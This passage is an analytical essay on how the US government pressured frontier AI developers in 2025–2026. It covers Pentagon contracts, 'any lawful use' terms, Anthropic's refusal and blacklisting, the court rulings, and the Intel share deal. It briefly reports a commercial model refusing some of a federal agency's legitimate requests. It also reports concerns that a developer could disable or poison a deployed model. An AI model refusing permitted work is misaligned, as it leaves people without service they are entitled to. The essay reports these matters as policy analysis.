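The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence and logistics. They also agreed to join tabletop exercises simulating real-world crises and to forecast the risks of their own future models. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

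The Pentagon and the labs were supposed to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the labs test datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, partly to "inform development / release of technologies". The labs would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and share projections of future trends.

Briefings about new threats were probably as close as the 2025 agreements came to giving the government a say in what the labs build. A briefing may well affect what engineers work on next, but the lab decides what to do with it. The prototypes were mostly adaptations of existing models. Anthropic planned to fine-tune its prototypes on Defense Department data, which means training an existing model further for a narrower job.

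The Pentagon got these forecasts by agreement, whereas Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require reports. An agreement was legally easier but left the companies more room to choose what to disclose. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts had so far offered little evidence and tended to emphasize risks that suited the labs. Her criticism is a good reason for officials to test the models themselves.

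### What the Pentagon actually committed

A contract ceiling is the most the government can spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. The government first obligates money, which means legally committing it to the agreement. The company then earns revenue only by doing the work.

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI when it made the award, 1% of the contract's ceiling. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, still listed total obligations of about $2.0 million when the record last changed on March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the contract's potential value by one dollar. Anthropic's initial obligation was also $1,999,998, and HigherGov listed no more than that as of August 2025.

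The public records therefore show payments of at most about $2 million to each of these two companies under the original agreements as of those dates. The Pentagon may have paid them more in other ways. Agencies also bought Claude through contractors, and spending on classified work may not appear in a public database.

Even the full $200 million ceiling would be small for a frontier lab. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported that November. Spread evenly over the full two years, the ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of that revenue. If the Pentagon spent it all in one quarter, it would be about 1.2%. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon obligated is about 0.01% of the quarter's revenue.

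The same $25 million would have been 1.8% of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The Pentagon's financial leverage was never large, and it shrank by more than 90% in a year because Anthropic's revenue grew while the Pentagon's business with it stayed the same size.

### What the money leaves out

Only the government can offer a lab classified work, give its engineers the Pentagon's test data, or tell them what the Pentagon's intelligence officers are worried about. A Pentagon contract may also be the best reference a company can get if it wants to sell to allied militaries. But such a contract can also hurt a company's reputation. In March 2026, demonstrators displayed "killer robots" in front of the Capitol to protest OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

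The government's influence over its other suppliers matters more. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a defense software company, and Amazon's cloud business hosted the versions Anthropic had built for national-security customers. Microsoft had put Anthropic's products into services it sold to the Pentagon, according to S&P Global. If the Pentagon tells its contractors not to use a model in their Pentagon work, the developer loses sales beyond its own government contracts.

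Anthropic's finance chief estimated that such an exclusion could cost the company hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic gave that estimate while asking a judge for relief, so it had an incentive to overestimate. But even the low end of the range is well above what the Pentagon was likely to pay Anthropic directly in a year.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The military used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. An agency that has built its working methods around one model can't replace it quickly, even if it pays almost nothing for it. Officials responded by looking for more suppliers and trying to remove the suppliers'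 conditions.

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

In 2025 the companies' own rules still applied to the Pentagon. OpenAI required every use under its contract to follow its usage policies, and Anthropic's contracts excluded two uses. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to end such arrangements in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the official in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

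A company that accepts an "any lawful use" clause agrees in advance to every use the law allows, including uses that its own usage policy could otherwise have prohibited. The government's lawyers will usually judge which uses are lawful. A court could disagree with them, but someone would first have to discover the use and sue, which is hard when the program is classified.

Hegseth's memorandum was an instruction to his own staff, so it could not bind a company that had not signed a contract with the new language. Any lab could refuse this condition of sale by giving up the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth also asked that vendors supply their newest models within 30 days of public release, and that military software let officials swap one component for another at commercial speed. Both requirements would make a lab's refusal less disruptive for the Pentagon, and labs would have much less room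 to bargain over terms because they would be easier to replace.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human involved. By mid-February 2026, these limits were holding up talks about extending the company's contract, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Pentagon Talks Snag on AI Surveillance, Weapons* (2026).

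In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense.

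Both limits therefore covered uses that were at least partly legal, so Anthropic could not keep them and also accept "any lawful use". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) of Massachusetts wrote to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. A Pentagon directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can change its own directives.

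The Pentagon had a serious argument, since its officials answer to an elected president and to Congress, and Amodei does not. Officials also told Axios that arguing with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable. They said an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's part in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Anthropic denied this, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

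If a company announces two bans in advance, nobody has to ask its permission during a mission, but someone still has to interpret the bans. People can reasonably disagree about how much data makes surveillance "mass", or whether a weapon is fully autonomous if an operator has four seconds to cancel its attack. A usage policy gives the company some claim to settle such cases, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to have that claim.

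On February 26, Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei refused to sign despite Hegseth's threats.

### What the other companies signed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks the next day. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

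OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes what the company called the relevant contract language. The Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. The contract also bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" already requires human control. Taken by itself, this restriction adds little to the "all lawful purposes" term, because it forbids only what another rule already forbids.

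OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing and verification, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date.

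A few days later, on March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that strengthened the surveillance terms. The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data, the example Amodei had used. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency may not use the system unless they sign a new agreement. On a plain reading this goes beyond existing law, so OpenAI did get a stricter limit than "any lawful use". But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, in which the government collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

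OpenAI also relied on running the system itself. It would provide the model only through the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety filters and have security-cleared employees involved. These controls could be more effective than the contract's wording, because on a classified network a company may never learn that a customer has broken a promise, whereas a filter can block a request when it is made. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement didn't provide. That seems right for a drone that has lost its connection, but less convincing for a weapon that can stay connected or a model that chooses targets in advance.

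The Pentagon wanted more control over the model's behavior than OpenAI says it gave. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that the company rejected the language. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. The section with the same heading is blacked out in the February 27 agreement, so outsiders can't check whether it contains the phrase.

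According to both accounts, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The government would find it very hard to get a retrained model through the Defense Production Act, but a company can agree to supply one without the use of any statute. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a lab could also turn down the request and still get the contract.

Google seems to have conceded more in April 2026. It agreed to let the government use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reports by The Information that Engadget and Axios summarized. The contract states that nobody should use the model for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no "right to control or veto" what the government does, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified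 deal*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance and weapons | Who sets the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it wanted in February 2026) | Military work outside its two limits | No mass domestic surveillance, no fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic |
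| OpenAI (published terms) | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | OpenAI |
| Google (reported terms) | Any lawful government purpose | Neither without appropriate human oversight, but no veto for Google | Google, which must adjust them on request |
| xAI (Lewin's description) | Lawful use with agreed safety mechanisms | Not public | Not public |

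On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that had not yet publicly released a model, according to Warren. The list did not include Anthropic, which three months earlier had been the only frontier developer with a model on those networks.

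Having so many suppliers probably gave the Pentagon more bargaining power than the 2025 money did, because each company knew that several others had accepted lawful use as the standard. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. She also complained in July that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of the contracts, so legislators could not tell whether all eight companies had accepted the same limits.

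### Who can switch the system off

In June, President Trump went further than Hegseth. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to make sure no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that national-security missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

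This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published terms. A company that runs a model in its own cloud can always switch it off. OpenAI also kept the right to update its classifiers, and a military user could fairly call the system degraded if an update blocked a request that used to work. A promise to give notice and keep the service running might satisfy the memorandum. It would be more reliable for the government to hold a copy of the weights and run it on its own machines, which would give it far more control over that model than it got in 2025. But the copy would soon become outdated, and the Pentagon would still need the company to deliver the next one.

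Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The order covers subcontractors too, and agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time. A lab that signs a contract and later keeps interfering with military uses could therefore lose its other national-security work, including work it does through a company like Palantir.

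Trump still left the labs free to stay out of this market. He told agencies to work with "willing" companies to help protect advanced AI from theft, but gave the agencies no new power over companies that were unwilling.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It is the program whose official language most resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a national AI project.

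Under the order, the energy secretary must build an American Science and Security Platform. It would connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, the government's large scientific datasets, and laboratories where robots run experiments. Researchers would use the data to train scientific foundation models, large models for fields such as biology or materials science. They would also build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

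The order set a series of deadlines:

- By January 23, 2026 (60 days), the energy secretary had to identify at least 20 important challenges in science and technology.
- By February 22 (90 days), the secretary had to identify the available computing, storage and networking, including what industry partners could supply.
- By March 24 (120 days), the secretary had to choose the first data and models and plan how to add more.
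- By July 22 (240 days), the secretary had to review the national laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments.
- By August 21 (270 days), the secretary had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

The last deadline required only a demonstration on a single problem, which would leave most of the platform still to build. Hegseth described the platform in January as "being developed". In June Trump told the energy secretary to use the mission to develop ways of applying AI to national security, which adds a task to the program but doesn't suggest the military already had a finished tool.

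An executive order can't appropriate money, so this one depended on what Congress made available. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced more than $320 million for related work. That is a substantial sum for research grants, but it is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026, and the project Aschenbrenner described would have needed trillions of dollars.

The department also announced memoranda of understanding that month with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such memoranda generally state an intention to work together without obliging a company to hand over anything.

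### A state project or a customer?

The main argument that this program could become a state AI project is based on what the Energy Department already has. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and have supercomputers, guarded sites, scientists with security clearances and decades of experience keeping secrets. A president who decided to bring frontier AI under government direction could expand this program much faster than build a new one.

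The June memorandum would also provide some of what the government lacks. Trump asked for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, and for a reserve of outside AI experts who could help the government when needed. Agencies may develop AI internally when a commercial product is unsuitable. In January, Hegseth had already promised that the military would "support and leverage" the Genesis platform.

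There is better evidence that the government is acting as a customer and host. Anthropic said in July 2025 that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff for work that includes nuclear deterrence. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Both laboratories adopted a private company's model instead of training a rival.

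The scientific models in the Genesis order also differ from a frontier lab's main product. A model that predicts how a new alloy will behave could be very valuable without being able to write software or plan a military operation. The order does not let the energy secretary take a company's weights, direct its training runs or stop it from serving other customers.

Hegseth's memorandum is also evidence against consolidation. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he credits competition among small teams for America's lead in commercial AI. In his June memorandum, Trump calls for models from multiple vendors and criticizes earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. Merging the labs into one project would make the military dependent on a single source, which both men said they wanted to avoid.

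Officials could change their minds after a serious attack or a Chinese breakthrough, and the national laboratories would then be the natural place to begin. An early sign would be a request to Congress for enough chips to train a general-purpose frontier model there. The department would also need people who know how to train such a model, and many of the best work for the companies on its partner list.

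## What happens to a developer that refuses?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term on February 26, 2026. The next day the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every military contractor. One court has since ruled most of this effort unlawful, but another has let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

### The orders of February 27

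At 3:47 p.m., President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies like the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He wrote that "major civil and criminal consequences" would follow if the company was unhelpful during those months. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred any contractor, supplier or partner of the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Both posts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

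Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done the most damage. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon and computing power to Anthropic, so on a literal reading it would have had to drop one of them as a customer.

Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on a shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. Over the next few days the Treasury ended all use of Anthropic's products, and the nuclear weapons agency inside the Energy Department issued stop-work orders.

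The formal justification came afterwards. On March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo describing the company as a risk. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4, the same day Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

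### The two statutes

Hegseth's determination rested on two laws, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic confirmed in its appeal brief (2026) that its Washington case concerned only the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, the 2018 procurement law. Its California case concerned the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, an older law that applies only to defense.

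| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
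| Reach | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | The agency's information technology more broadly, including what contractors use in its work |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
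| Outcome so far | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | The Pentagon won on September 25, 2026 |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under section 3252, the defense secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered. To challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law, a company must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

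Section 3252 doesn't let the defense secretary exclude a company from other agencies or make contractors drop it from work that has nothing to do with sensitive defense systems. The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the February and March orders on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech.

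To win its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin found much of the evidence in the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic's two limits had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start, and while they were in place the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials first raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

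Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to keep Claude. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

The government also retreated from its technical claims. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what users ask. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many technology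 suppliers could do the same, and that openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company an "adversary" under section 3252.

She also found serious procedural faults. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures.

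Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to issue his order. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law, so the announcement did not necessarily defy the court ruling.

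### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend that second designation while it considered the case. As quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

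Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA reports that the majority instead took the word to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. The majority took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. By those definitions, a supplier that designs its product to withhold a function the Pentagon wants is a supply-chain risk, even if it does so openly. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

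The majority reasoned that Anthropic could pose a risk even if it can't reach an installed model, because it shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version "trapped in amber" indefinitely. A developer's ordinary influence over its own product was therefore enough to create the risk, without a back door or a remote switch.

The judges also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, considered the company's reply and rejected it on June 3. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

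The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term.

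The two courts could rule differently on the designations without contradicting each other, because one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first, narrower statute. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events.

The majority's explanation works fairly well for the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude, since an unresolved contract dispute is an obvious reason to change suppliers. It works much less well for Trump's wider ban, which was at issue in the case before Lin but not in the D.C. Circuit, because the Treasury, for example, had no contract dispute over autonomous weapons. Michael's memo also fits poorly with the majority's explanation, because he counted Anthropic's conduct in the press as part of the risk.

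Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and so did not reach the free-speech question. She thought that "manipulate", in a list beginning with sabotage and malicious functions, must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. A contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes would not qualify. I find her reading more natural, since

 the broad definition leaves "sabotage" and "maliciously" with little work to do. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it had written "an adversary".

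### The government's worry about reliability

Whatever its motives on February 27, the Pentagon had real reasons to worry about depending on Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of essential military AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over some lawful uses.

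As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with minutes to act would reasonably not want to phone a supplier. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive's disputed questions about the Maduro raid had made him doubt that the software would keep working.

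A supplier can also obstruct the government unintentionally. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence. But a similar refusal in a military system could be dangerous, and testing might not find every case in advance.

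These are good reasons to use several suppliers or to stop buying Claude, but weaker grounds for an official finding that Anthropic is a security risk. At the appeal hearing, the company's lawyer said that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But Claude was also inside products the Pentagon bought from other companies. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could already deal with subcontractors, and that the Pentagon had never explained why those rules were inadequate.

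### Could the Pentagon exclude any developer that keeps limits?

If the majority is right, the Pentagon could probably exclude any developer whose limits it considers unacceptable. Every frontier developer shapes its models through training, every customer eventually needs a newer version, and any developer that keeps a limit is declining to allow some use. The developer's motive wouldn't matter, and judges would largely defer to the defense secretary on whether a milder measure would be enough.

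OpenAI might fit the majority's definition better than Anthropic does, because it controls the cloud service and the filters and can block a request as a user makes it. Anthropic could not block requests to an installed copy of Claude. OpenAI is safer mainly because the Pentagon accepted its terms, and a later defense secretary might not. Google, which reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, is at less risk, though it too trains the next version of its model.

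The secretary would still have to make the required findings, and even the majority would not allow an exclusion that punished a company for its speech. A developer that criticizes the Pentagon but signs the contract therefore has a stronger free-speech claim than one that refuses to sign. The law covers only government purchasing, so officials can't use it to stop a developer from selling to the public.

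Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

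The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

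### What refusal cost Anthropic

The full blacklisting lasted less than four weeks before Lin blocked it, but it did some damage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warned that a lasting ban could cost it billions of dollars, including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients.

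Meanwhile the rest of Anthropic's business grew rapidly. Fortune reported, citing the company's securities filing, that revenue rose about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then about 47% to reach $17 billion in the third. Those rates imply roughly $33 billion over the three quarters. Losing $3 billion to the ban in that period would have been painful but survivable, at about 9% of revenue.

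The government argued in court that Anthropic's growth showed the company had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because most of the growth came after she had blocked the orders. Nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if Amazon and other military contractors had been forced to abandon it. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout, so the growth is good evidence that a lab with strong commercial demand can survive exclusion from Pentagon work. A smaller developer that depended on defense sales might not survive it.

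Other developers took the business, but OpenAI still obtained stricter surveillance terms within days of the blacklisting. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and technology trade groups filed another.

The Pentagon therefore got other suppliers, but it did not get the version of Claude it had originally demanded, without Anthropic's two limits. The Commerce Department's export restrictions in June won more concessions from Anthropic in eighteen days than the blacklisting had in over three months, probably because they threatened its sales to all customers. But the commitments Anthropic announced did not include dropping either limit.

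## Does part ownership give the government control?

A shareholder can influence a company by voting, without needing a court or an emergency law. In August 2025 the government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel worth more than $10 billion, but promised to vote with Intel's board in nearly every case. Since then Trump has talked about taking shares in AI developers. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials little control by itself. They would have more control if the shares carried a veto, or if they used their other powers over the company to get what they couldn't get by voting.

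### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion toward factories in four states, in installments as Intel met construction milestones. Intel had also won about $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program for making defense and intelligence chips. Neither award gave the government any shares, according to an Intel shareholder's lawsuit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026).

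Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory money by late June 2025. On August 22 it agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in return for the rest. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, divides the exchange into two parts:

- The government would pay the remaining $5.695 billion in factory grants early and receive 274.583 million shares, at about $20.74 each.
- It would pay $3.1748 billion under Secure Enclave on that program's existing terms and receive 158.74 million shares, at $20.00 each. These shares stay in escrow until the government makes the payments.

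That totals $8.87 billion for 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 a share. The percentage seems to have been chosen first, since a document quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* suggests that the price came from dividing the unpaid grants by the number of shares that made up 9.9% of Intel. Because Intel issued new shares, the government's stake in the enlarged total is closer to 9.0%.

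Fortune (2025) put Intel's market value at about $108 billion at the time. At that valuation, the government's shares were worth about $10.7 billion, nearly $2 billion more than it was paying. The value of the full stake changes by $433 million for every dollar Intel's share price rises or falls.

The escrow terms also favor the government. If Secure Enclave ended with $1 billion unpaid, 50 million shares would remain in escrow. The government would get 25 million of them for free, and Intel would cancel the rest.

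### What the Intel shares let the government do

Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner with no seat on the board. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board doesn't recommend, which in effect gives the government's votes to the directors. If every shareholder voted, a rival group trying to replace the directors would need about 55% of the votes outside the government's block. Paisner complains that Intel could have issued nonvoting shares instead, which would have favored neither side in a contested election.

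The department can vote freely in a few cases, including on a proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. Officials might argue that this exception covers a merger with a foreign company or a plan to abandon defense work. They would still have only about 9% of the votes, so they would need many other shareholders to vote with them.

The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if, within five years, Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's shares were then trading at $40, the government could make a paper profit of $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense. That gives Intel a good reason to keep the foundry, so the warrants probably influence that important decision more than the government's votes do.

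In exchange for its shares, the government gave up a more direct form of control. Under the 2024 grant agreement, it could suspend or cancel payments if Intel finished a factory late. The new deal released Intel from nearly all its duties under that agreement, as far as the law allows, except those for Secure Enclave. A September 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Trump was giving Intel billions of dollars and "asking for nothing in return". That overlooks the shares, but the criticism is fair if the money was meant to get factories built.

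### How officials got the deal

The government put heavy pressure on Intel before owning any of its shares. On August 7, 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over business ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. According to a Reuters report quoted in Paisner's complaint, Trump later said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and "ended up giving us $10 billion".

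David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, then told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the discussion for a negotiation, according to court documents reported by WIRED and summarized in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but warned of consequences he couldn't predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

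According to the board's minutes, the proposed terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". At the market price, Intel could have sold the same number of shares for nearly $2 billion more, although a sale that large would probably have pushed the price down. The directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. That may be true, but a company can win concessions while acting under a threat.

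Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute called this coercion. In remarks that the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) took from WIRED, he warned that companies would start basing decisions on what was politically necessary instead of what was good for the business.

The government had no known stake in Nvidia when Trump helped get Jensen Huang reinstated there. If a president can influence who runs a company in which the government owns no shares, a small shareholding may add little to that power.

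### Does the CHIPS Act allow the government to take shares?

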